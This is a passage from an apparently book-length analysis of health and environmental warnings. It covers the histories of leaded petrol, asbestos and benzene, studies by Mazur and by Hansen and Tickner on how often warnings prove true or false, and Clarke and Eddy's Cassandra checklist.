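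Manufacturers called the difference small, which is true for a single child but not for a population. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 23 people in 1,000 score below 70 and about 23 score above 130. If everyone scored five points lower, about 48 would fall below 70 and only about 10 would stay above 130.

Critics also attacked Needleman's choice of children and statistical methods, and a complaint led to a university hearing, which cleared Needleman of misconduct in 1992. Replication did more to settle the matter. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. IQ was about six points lower at a blood lead level of 10 micrograms per decilitre than at a level below 1, and the next 10 micrograms lowered it by less. Lead therefore did the most damage per microgram at the lowest doses,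 the opposite of what the usual argument about dose implies.

By 1979 American refiners were already using less lead, and concern about children's brains was only part of the reason. In 1970 General Motors had announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet clean-air rules, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction on health grounds in 1973 and won in court in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the amount in the average American's blood fell by 37 percent. The average child's blood contained 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. The timing leaves little doubt that the reduction of lead in petrol caused much of this fall, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years.

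The United States finished the phase-out for cars in 1995. West Germany had cut the permitted lead content in 1972 and again in 1976, at little cost to its economy, while Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly. The European Union ended general sales of leaded petrol in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. MTBE, an additive that refiners used in place of lead, polluted groundwater and is the subject of a chapter in the 2001 volume.

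Three American researchers, Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben, estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each, to childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol. The World Health Organization attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead from all sources, chiefly through heart disease. The estimate of deaths is less certain than the IQ estimate because it depends on how much one trusts the association between lead and heart disease in adults.

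### Asbestos

In 1898, when the asbestos industry was about twenty years old, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, that officials ignored Deane and the women inspectors who made similar reports in 1909 and 1910, although nobody had refuted them.

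In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in the room where he had started. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906 but added that factories now took more trouble over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the patient's story. Also in 1906, a French inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about fifty deaths among women at an asbestos mill. He recommended enclosing the dust, ventilating the machines and giving workers respirators, according to Greenberg, who adds that the mill had switched from cotton only five years earlier. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

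Britain's government commissioned the first proper survey of asbestos workers at the end of the 1920s. E.R.A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C.W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers and found that about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody with less than four years in the trade had it, but 66 percent of those with twenty years or more did. The true figures were probably higher, because the survey missed workers who had already left because of ill health. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them before 1969.

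The link to cancer took longer to establish. Doctors described lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany began to compensate the victims in 1943. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among workers at its Rochdale factory. Doll traced 113 men who had worked in the dustiest areas for at least twenty years. Eleven of them had died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected from national rates. Doll put the men's risk at about ten times the normal level and published the result in 1955, although the company's directors tried to stop him.

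The men in Doll's study had started work before the 1931 rules took effect, which left open whether the cleaner factories of the 1950s were safe. Lung cancer usually appears twenty to twenty-five years after first exposure, so nobody could yet know. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". A manufacturer can always say that the figures describe conditions it has since improved, and by the time anyone can test the claim, conditions have changed again. The effect of asbestos also became harder to isolate as more people smoked. In one later study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five, smoking alone by about ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

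Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was easier to link to asbestos because it is very rare in people who have never been exposed to it. In 1960 J.C. Wagner and colleagues described 47 cases from South Africa's mining districts and found past exposure in 45 of them. Some patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause the tumour, which appeared about forty years later.

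In the United States, a manufacturer refused to show its records to Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor. He instead used the insulation workers' union's lists to trace 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when about 6.6 such deaths were expected. Of 392 men with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. These men installed asbestos products rather than made them, so the British factory rules would not have protected them either. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

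Britain set new asbestos limits in 1969, tightened them in the 1980s, and banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos, or chrysotile, in 1999. The rest of the European Union had to follow by 2005.

In the United States, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The court also objected to the cost, which for the ban on asbestos pipe was $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. Even a fully vindicated warning could lead to a remedy that was poor value by the standards Lomborg applied to pesticides. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, including brake parts, gaskets and the filters that some chlorine plants use. Some of those plants have up to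 twelve years to change over.

Three American companies were still using asbestos in manufacturing in May 2026, according to *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban* (Borst, 2026). Chemical trade associations challenged the EPA's asbestos ban as too strict, and a steelworkers' union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. Its opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), holds that none of the challengers had shown a right to sue, so it does not consider whether the ban is lawful. A footnote notes that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the ban, which stands for now, does nothing about the asbestos already in buildings or about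 workers who have already breathed the dust.

The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto forecast about 250,000 mesothelioma deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years, and Gee and Greenberg raised the possible total to 400,000 by adding lung cancer and asbestosis. The forecasts may have been somewhat high. In 1995 Peto had expected mesothelioma deaths among British men alone to peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year, but deaths among men and women together levelled off in the 2010s at about 2,500 a year.

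### Benzene

Benzene is a cheap solvent that dissolves rubber very well. In 1897 a Swedish doctor, C.G. Santesson, described young women in a bicycle-tyre factory whose bone marrow had stopped making enough blood cells, a condition called aplastic anaemia. A 1926 survey of twelve American plants found abnormally low white blood cell counts in 32 percent of workers, at air concentrations of 90 parts per million (ppm) and above. Several investigators soon urged factories to use other solvents. Alice Hamilton, who had spoken against leaded petrol, warned in 1928 about continuous exposure to even small amounts, as eLCOSH's *What They Knew, When They Knew It* records.

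French doctors published the first case of leukaemia in a benzene worker in the same year. More followed, but single cases cannot show how much a chemical raises the risk, since some workers would get leukaemia anyway. Poisonings, however, could be attributed to benzene without statistics. Infante, in *Benzene*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, cites reports from 1939 of 89 poisonings and three leukaemias, with two of the poisonings at concentrations below 25 ppm and 10 ppm. Yet in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, whose recommendations many employers followed, set its limit at 100 ppm. Two years later a review for the American Petroleum Institute said that the only absolutely safe level was zero, but recommended 50 ppm or less.

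In some countries, workers' exposure to benzene rose despite earlier warnings. Shoemakers in Turkey switched to benzene-based glue in 1961 because it was cheaper, and by the 1970s doctors there were treating an epidemic of aplastic anaemia and leukaemia. In northern Italy, the risk of acute leukaemia among heavily exposed printers and shoemakers was at least twenty times the normal level.

*Leukaemia in Benzene Workers*, published in 1977 by Infante, Wagoner and colleagues, was the first study to follow a defined group of benzene workers over time. It traced men who had made a rubber-based food wrap in the 1940s, counted their deaths up to 1975, and compared these with deaths in two groups of men who had not worked with benzene. Seven of the workers had died of leukaemia, about five times as many as expected, and the excess was tenfold for the types most closely linked to benzene. Industry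 consultants called the deaths a random cluster. Seven is a small number, but chance alone would produce so large an excess less than once in 500 tries, and earlier case reports had already suggested a link between benzene and leukaemia.

Within months, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered the workplace limit cut from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The petroleum institute sued, and the Fifth Circuit blocked first the emergency order and then the permanent rule. In July 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the decision against the permanent rule. OSHA had reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. The court held that the agency must first show a significant risk at the existing limit, if possible with numbers. It said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly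 not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. (Infante's chapter gives the chlorinated water risk as one in a million.) OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as significant.

The ruling forced OSHA to answer the sceptics' question about how large a risk is at real doses. In 1987 it estimated that even 1 ppm would cause about ten extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life, and it set the limit there because it thought industry could not afford a lower one. Infante and a colleague calculated that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, a related cancer. This toll depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. A later analysis of the same workers gave between 0.02 and 5.1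 extra deaths per 1,000 for the types of leukaemia it covered, although Infante argues that its choice of follow-up period biased the result.

Large studies in China in the 1990s shifted the argument about benzene towards lower doses by reporting more blood disease at average exposures of around 1 ppm. Consultants to the chemical industry disputed the exposure estimates. The American legal limit is still 1 ppm. The European Union's fell to 0.2 ppm in April 2026. According to *Uncovered* (2023), an investigation by the campaign group Transport & Environment, industry had pushed against stricter limits. The hygienists' organisation that recommended a limit of 100 ppm in 1946 now recommends 0.02 ppm.

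### Counting the years

The length of each delay depends on which warning counts as the first and which action counts as the response. The table gives the main candidates, using American dates for lead and benzene and British dates for asbestos.

| Starting point | Years to first lasting national rule | Years to ban or current limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lead in petrol** | **1973** | **1995** |
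| Clark's letter, 1922 | 51 | 73 |
| Washington conference, 1925 | 48 | 70 |
| Patterson's article, 1965 | 8 | 30 |
| **Asbestos** | **1931** (dust), **1969** (revised limits) | **1999** |
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 101 |
| Merewether and Price, 1930 | 1 | 69 |
| Doll on lung cancer, 1955 | 14 | 44 |
| Wagner on mesothelioma, 1960 | 9 | 39 |
| **Benzene** | **1971** (10 ppm) | **1987** (1 ppm) |
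| Santesson on bone marrow, 1897 | 74 | 90 |
| First leukaemia case, 1928 | 43 | 59 |
| First study of a defined group, 1977 | Rule already in force | 10 |

Worldwide sales of leaded petrol ended in Algeria, 99 years after Clark's letter. The 2024 asbestos ban came 106 years after American insurers refused to cover asbestos workers.

The European Environment Agency calls Deane's 1898 report the first "clear and credible" warning about asbestos, and counting from that report to the ban gives the famous delay of 101 years. But Deane warned of lung damage, which the 1931 rules did address, though feebly. The bans came mainly because of cancers that nobody suspected in 1898, so the 101 years don't measure how long it took to act on Deane's warning. The agency's preface also says that the hazard took people by surprise, which is true of mesothelioma, one of those cancers, but not of asbestosis,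 the lung disease Deane described.

Dates of bans also exaggerate the delay, because consumption often falls before a ban. The European Union imported more than 800,000 tonnes of asbestos a year until 1980, but only 100,000 tonnes in 1993. American use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by 2020, mainly because of lawsuits and workplace limits. The date of a first rule, however, can make a government look quicker than it was, as with British dust rules that inspectors hardly enforced.

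The fairest way to measure the delay is probably from the first study that should have convinced a careful outsider. Even by that measure, 44 years passed between Doll's study and Britain's ban on white asbestos, and 30 between Patterson's article and the end of leaded petrol in American cars. The agency is right that governments were late in these cases, though usually by decades rather than a century.

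### Hand-picked cases and heavy doses

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that most warnings are right. The agency chose well-known hazards, which became well known because they caused harm. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 chemicals, a historian who wrote about only the ten harmful ones would accurately describe ten warnings that deserved attention, but could not tell from those cases that the other 90 warnings were false.

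The agency has more or less conceded the point. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner state that every case in the first volume was a real hazard that governments had failed to prevent. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. That was a weak test, because Wildavsky's book and the American Council on Science and Health's list had already published many candidates. For that chapter, Hansen and Tickner went through such lists and accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as regulatory false positives.

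Hindsight affects the choice of warnings as well as the choice of chemicals. Someone who searches backwards from a known disaster will nearly always find a doctor or an inspector who predicted it, but will not find the equally worried inspectors whose fears proved unfounded. Some of the historians had also taken part in the disputes they described. Needleman co-wrote the chapter on lead, and Infante wrote the one on benzene. Few people knew the evidence as well, but they were judging their own critics.

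The sceptics also reply that the victims' doses were far higher than the public's. Benzene victims in Italy and Turkey mostly breathed between 150 and 650 ppm, roughly 1,000 times the present European limit and several hundred thousand times the level in ordinary city air. The men Doll and Selikoff studied had spent decades in thick dust. Ames and Gold thought pesticide residues trivial but wanted stricter rules for workers, so these histories do not contradict them. Infante says the precautionary principle is "not relevant" to benzene at work, because people already knew it was killing workers. The benzene story is therefore strong evidence that employers and governments neglect proven dangers, but it helps little in deciding what to do about a doubtful warning.

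The reply is only partly right for asbestos, because mesothelioma also affected people outside the factories. More than half of the 76 mesothelioma patients in a London hospital's records, published in 1965, had worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

The reply fails for lead. Lead harmed the general public, each child's blood contained only a few millionths of a gram per decilitre, and most of those harmed had no symptoms that a doctor would have noticed. Kehoe had defended leaded petrol with much the same arguments that others later used to dismiss pesticide residues, namely that the amounts were small, that the substance also occurred naturally and that nobody could point to a patient. Those arguments hold up much better for cranberries, where the tumours in rats came from a process with a threshold,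 than for lead, which has no known threshold for its effect on a child's brain.

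## The view that true and false warnings can be told apart early

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, an engineer turned sociologist at Syracuse University, asked whether the warnings that proved right had looked different at the start from those that proved wrong. If they had, an official could use the difference to judge a new warning without waiting thirty years. Wildavsky and the European Environment Agency chose their own cases, but Mazur used a list that somebody else had drawn up in the 1970s, before the evidence on many of the cases had come in.

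### Lawless's list

The list came from Edward Lawless's casebook *Technology and social shock* (1977). Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public, and it wrote up 45 of them. The team wanted the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in choosing them. It left out transport accidents, industrial fires and unsafe working conditions. Mazur took 31 health warnings from between 1948 and 1971 from the collection.

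A list like this is fairer than one compiled by a campaigner or a sceptic after the event, but it isn't a random sample, because every case had already reached the popular news. It also leaves out workplaces, where the heaviest exposures occur and where Ames and Gold, like the European Environment Agency, found neglected dangers.

Mazur then judged each warning true or false by the science of about 2000. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) applies this method to the claim that adding fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth would harm people's health. The article relies mostly on a 1993 review by a committee of the US National Research Council, which found no credible evidence of a link between fluoride in water and cancer, though more than 50 studies had looked for one. Campaigners against fluoridation preferred the work of John Yiamouyiannis, who had compared American cities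 and found more cancer deaths where the water contained fluoride. His comparisons did not adjust properly for age, and cities with older residents have more cancer regardless of fluoride.

Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings true and 13 false, whereas Hansen and Tickner found no false alarms in the first volume of *Late lessons*.

The thalidomide warning was true and the cranberry warning was false. The table shows the current evidence on nine other warnings, most of which appear in *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), Resources for the Future's notice of a talk by Mazur.

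| Subject of the warning | Evidence now |
| --- | --- |
| Asbestos | Causes lung cancer, mesothelioma and asbestosis |
| Mercury pollution | Mercury in fish can harm the developing brain |
| X-rays | Cause cancer, with the risk rising with the dose |
| Fallout from nuclear tests | Caused some thyroid cancers; the total toll is uncertain |
| Birth control pills | Raise the risk of blood clots and breast cancer, lower that of ovarian cancer |
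| DDT | Harmed birds; the evidence on people is less clear |
| Fluoridated water | No good evidence of cancer; scientists still dispute effects on the brain |
| Cyclamates (sweeteners) | IARC Group 3; legal in European food, banned in American food |
| Monosodium glutamate | No consistent evidence of serious harm in ordinary amounts |

The top four are plainly true warnings, and the bottom two look false or nearly so. Whether the other three were true depends on which claim a judge treats as central. A tenth case concerned the storage of radioactive waste, and thirty years is a short time in which to judge a warning about that.

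### What separated the two groups

The best clue to whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners. The thalidomide and cranberry warnings fit this pattern, since doctors raised the first and a cabinet secretary raised the second. A likely reason is that colleagues and journal editors check researchers' work before reporters hear of it, while officials and campaigners can go straight to the press.

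A warning's argument could be a much poorer guide to whether it was true. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) compares the American protests of the 1950s against fluoridation with those against fallout from nuclear tests. The fluoride protesters came mostly from the political right and the fallout protesters from the left, yet their arguments were nearly interchangeable. Both groups objected to forcing small doses of a known poison on whole populations, thought the poison would become more concentrated along the food chain, and feared cancer above all. The fallout protesters were right that fallout could cause cancer, but the fluoride protesters were apparently wrong about fluoride.

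A scientist's support for a campaign did not guarantee its accuracy either. Linus Pauling, an outstanding chemist, wrote that each series of tests releasing ten megatons of fission products might sacrifice 100,000 lives. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, played down the danger. Mazur thought that scientists on both sides distorted the facts to suit their politics.

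Anderson's review in Resources also found that warnings were more likely to prove true if they appeared alone than if they came amid other health scares. The history of fluoridation may explain why. Opposition peaked in the early 1950s and again in 1964, when many Americans feared communism and socialised medicine, and then around 1970, as the environmental movement took off. Mazur compares this to a surfer catching a wave. Activists and journalists were readier to take up fluoridation in those years, whatever the state of the evidence.

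Mazur found that neither the amount nor the tone of news coverage helped separate true warnings from false ones. Warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed hard were no more or less likely to be true than those that got routine coverage. But all of Lawless's cases had made the news, so Mazur could only compare heavy publicity with lighter publicity. A reviewer for *Choice* pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of true warnings that got no hype and no response.

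### How much 31 cases can show

Eighteen out of 31 is 58 percent. If one treats the cases as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 74 percent, so the cases don't show whether most warnings of the period were true.

The comparison between sources rests on even smaller groups. In an invented example, 14 of the warnings came from ordinary research and 12 of those were true (86 percent), while six of the other 17 were true (35 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 100 tries, which is fairly convincing. But if one research warning changed from true to false and two of the others changed from false to true, the shares would become 79 and 47 percent, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven.

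Mazur made the judgements alone, and some of the evidence has changed since. The 1993 committee had accepted 4 parts per million as an interim limit for fluoride in drinking water. In 2006 another committee of the same council called for a lower limit, because 4 parts per million could severely damage children's teeth and probably led to more broken bones. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 parts per million tend to have lower IQs. American towns aim for 0.7, and the programme found too little evidence to judge whether that level affects IQ.

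In 2001 Mazur cited an editorial about brain damage in rats as an example of campaigners fitting any result to their beliefs. The example was reasonable at the time, because the rats given more fluoride had shown less damage. The claim about cancer still looks false, but anyone scoring the whole fluoride warning today would have to hesitate over whether fluoride harms the brain.

The study is also somewhat circular. Mazur found that warnings from scientific institutions tended to be true, but relied on scientific institutions to say which were true. A campaigner's worry stays unproven if researchers never take it seriously enough to study it. This could easily have happened with fluoride. Mazur noted that opponents of fluoridation included respectable scientists and doctors, whom commentators dismissed along with the cranks. Mazur also called it reckless of the Public Health Service to recommend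 fluoridation nationwide in 1950, only five years into a planned ten-year trial.

Another difficulty is that Mazur planned to search the cases for "hallmarks", according to a grant summary on Grantome. Anyone who tries enough features on 31 cases will find one that happens to separate the true warnings from the false ones. The proper test would be to try the hallmarks on a new set of warnings.

*Silent Spring* fits the rule about sources poorly. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. The fallout protests had already taught Americans to fear invisible poisons, and Carson made use of that fear. In the opening fable, a white powder that fell like snow lies on the roofs of the stricken town, and a few pages later the book calls chemicals the partners of radiation. So the most influential warning of the period lacked both of the features that Mazur associated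 with true warnings, although it was right about the birds. One could reply that Carson was reporting other people's research, much of it from recognised institutions. But then the rule depends on whether the "source" is the person who raises the alarm or the scientists that person cites, and most campaigners can cite some scientist.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. Widespread fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism began with a 1998 paper in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, by doctors at a London teaching hospital. The paper described only twelve children, and the journal retracted it in 2010.

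Even a rough clue can help when the decision is close. In the earlier invented example, 100 chemicals had failed an animal test and ten of them were dangerous. Suppose the source of a warning is as informative as in the first invented split, where research produced 12 of the 18 true warnings but only two of the 13 false ones. A warning from researchers about one of the 100 chemicals would then have about a one-in-three chance of being right, and a warning from anybody else about a 4 percent chance. If a dangerous chemical does $10 billion of damage and a substitute costs $200 million, the government should act on any chance above 2 percent, so it should act on both warnings. If the substitute costs $1.5 billion, the threshold rises to 15 percent, and the government should act only on the researchers' warning.

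### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism at the White House, and R.P. Eddy, who runs a business-intelligence firm, noticed that inquiries after a disaster often find an expert who had predicted it. In *Warnings* (2017), they studied a handful of these experts, whom they call Cassandras. None of the cases was about a chemical. One expert had predicted the flooding of New Orleans, another the size of the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, and another the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

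Clarke and Eddy drew up a checklist of 24 factors from these histories, grouped under four headings. The user rates each heading high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, *Warnings*, 2017). The ratings make up what Clarke and Eddy call the "Cassandra Coefficient", which has no formula. They prefer to rely on an analyst's judgement, according to Garber's review for a defence journal (*Warnings*, 2017).

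| Heading | Some of the questions |
| --- | --- |
| The warner | Is this a recognised expert who has data, feels a duty to speak and has not predicted disasters before? |
| The audience | Is anyone clearly responsible for acting? Can they follow the evidence, or are they busy with another agenda? |
| The issue | Is the disaster unprecedented? Does it sound absurd, or so large that people would rather not think about it? |
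| The critics | Do they find fault with the data, or reject the warning out of hand? Do they have a stake in the outcome? |

Clarke wrote in *Cultivating Cassandras*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, that features like these should make it possible to tell in advance who is probably right and who is spreading baseless fear. The second half of the book applies these features to seven possible disasters, including pandemics, asteroid strikes and artificial intelligence.

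Many of the factors, however, help predict whether people will ignore a warning, not whether it is true. For example, how busy officials are doesn't affect whether a levee will hold. People find an unprecedented disaster harder to believe in, but most such disasters also don't happen in the following year. Clarke and Eddy describe the score as the likelihood that a warner is both accurate and at risk of being ignored, so a user can't tell which of the two a high score reflects.

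Clarke and Eddy derived the checklist from warnings that came true and did not test it on a comparable set that proved false. They do mention some failures, such as the millennium bug and the "population bomb", a forecast of worsening famines from the 1970s onwards. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who picks shares for a living, found it unclear in *Book review* (2018) how the checklist would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. The missing test matters because a feature that all true warners share does not help to identify them if false warners share it too. The blogger gives the example of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. Thousands of equally competent people try to attract attention by saying that something is wrong with some company, and most investors would do badly to believe them.

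The blogger Bayesian Investor also tried the checklist on the Madoff fraud, one of the cases Clarke and Eddy had used to build it. The warner scored high, the audience moderate, and the issue and the critics low, so the warning would have received fairly low priority. Other users might score the case differently, which is itself a weakness of the checklist. On several further warnings, including the old joke about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), the blogger could only conclude "maybe".

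The fluoride dispute is a small test of this view on a chemical. Yiamouyiannis had data, stood by the cancer claim for more than twenty years and was scorned, all of which fit the description of a Cassandra. The evidence against the claim comes under the heading of critics, who found a specific fault in the comparison of cities that anybody could check.

Clarke told Big Think that critics of James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects the seas to rise much faster than UN forecasts suggest, never say that his data are wrong, only that his conclusions go too far. Clarke takes this as a sign that such critics are too cautious. This reasoning works less well for the cranberry warning, because the rat data behind it were also sound, and a critic who accepted them and objected only to the conclusion about people would have been right.

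## How the same cases produce opposite scores

Testing Mazur's hallmarks, or Clarke and Eddy's checklist, requires a list of past warnings that someone has already judged true or false. Mazur's list had 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, but other lists are far more lopsided. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as false. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, examined 26 environmental alarms and judged them all false.

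Several cases appear on both lists. One is acid rain, which forms when sulphur and nitrogen gases, mostly from burning fuel, turn to acid in the air. Both pairs of researchers cite the ten-year research programme that the US Congress set up to study it. Hansen and Tickner report that the programme found no harm to most forests but some damage to sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, and they score acid rain as a real risk. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, report that the programme found little environmental damage and no harm to people, and they score the warning false.

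The two summaries are much closer than the two scores. Hansen and Tickner considered damage to some forests enough to make the risk real, while Green and Armstrong asked whether the predicted disaster had happened.

### The 88 complaints

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the review that Hansen and Tickner restated six years later. The three researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and collected cases that somebody had called false positives. Most of the cases came from four works, including Wildavsky's book, Mazur's book and the American Council on Science and Health's list.

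They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They borrowed the phrase from a scale used by climate scientists, on which high confidence means 67 to 95 percent. A ban, a restriction or a compulsory label counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. They looked for evidence first from international bodies such as WHO, then from national agencies, and used individual studies only if neither had reviewed the subject. They usually did not count a case as a false positive if expert panels disagreed about it.

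| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or wildlife meet it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | Measles vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | The critics looked at one harm and left out others | Nuclear power (accidents but not waste) |
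| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one danger would create another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Saccharin |

Only one of the four accepted cases, the warning label on saccharin, concerned a chemical. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that extra maize should be planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin much of the crop again. The disease returned but did far less damage. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. WHO and others have since found irradiated food safe to eat.

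The fourth case began at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, where a soldier died in 1976 of a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. By the rule p × L > C, vaccination was worth the money if the chance of a pandemic that costly was above 3.5 percent, or about 7 percent if the vaccine could prevent only half the loss. Hansen and Tickner agree that the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

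The vaccination programme still did harm. Officials suspended it in December after 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus spread, but officials thought it would then take too long to distribute.

### Recounting the table

Hansen and Tickner print their verdict on every case, so anyone can count the cases differently.

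| Cases in the count | False | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 88 | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only real risks and false positives | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| The same, plus every unregulated alarm as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| The same again, plus every undecided case as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

The usual summary, four out of 88, counts every undecided case as a failed complaint. It seems fairer to leave those cases out, which gives 13 percent. The 35 percent is an upper limit for the cases with some kind of answer, and certainly too high, because several of the unregulated alarms were not false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious pelvic infections, and another concerned Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas that IARC now classifies as probably carcinogenic to humans (Group 2A). The 63 percent isn't a serious estimate either, but it shows how much the result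 depends on the undecided cases.

Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation makes more sense for judging regulators than for judging warnings. No government stopped giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of the autism scare, so the case can't be a regulatory false positive. Yet the warning was as false as any on the list, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of it.

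More importantly, none of these percentages measures how often precaution goes wrong. The 88 cases are complaints, so the count shows only how many complaints held up. Suppose governments had made 1,000 precautionary rules, 300 of them against risks that did not exist, and critics had mostly complained about the other 700. Hansen and colleagues could have found four valid complaints among the 88 even though 30 percent of the rules were mistakes. They could also have found four if those were the only mistakes in all 1,000 rules. To tell which was true, somebody would have to pick rules at random and check whether each risk was real, including for rules nobody complained about.

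Critics have reason to pick the most glaring errors, so if most of their favourite examples turn out not to be errors, that suggests errors are rare. This inference is good only up to a point, because critics write about scares that their readers remember, and a mistaken rule against an obscure solvent may never attract a complaint.

Showing that something is harmless also takes a great deal of research. Hansen and Tickner mention that saccharin and food irradiation are among the most heavily tested hazards. After a government bans a minor product, its maker has little reason to pay for more studies, so the case may stay undecided for good. IARC placed only one substance, caprolactam, in its group for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, and it abolished the group in 2019. Even the cranberry scare is counted as undecided.

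The percentages also depend on what counts as one case. "Pesticides" is a single entry, and so is "perc in a Harlem school", a complaint about dry-cleaning solvent in one building. The dispute over dioxin takes up four entries: dioxin itself, Agent Orange, the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and the town of Times Beach. Second-hand smoke has three entries with different verdicts: real for lung cancer, too narrow for breast cancer and undecided for hearing loss. Someone who split "pesticides" into fifty chemicals would get different percentages from the same evidence.

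### Cox's objection and the reply

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called it an excellent idea to check how often precaution misfires, but thought that Hansen and colleagues had been far too ready to label a risk "real". Cox objected that they had:

- counted a company's contamination of its own product as proof of a risk;
- treated the lack of a known threshold as a sign of danger;
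- used regulators' deliberately cautious upper bounds as if they were true values;
- assumed that children ate contaminated soil, and taken this as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified;
- read uncertain associations between exposure and disease as cause and effect.

Cox argued that under such criteria even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the search found so few false positives.

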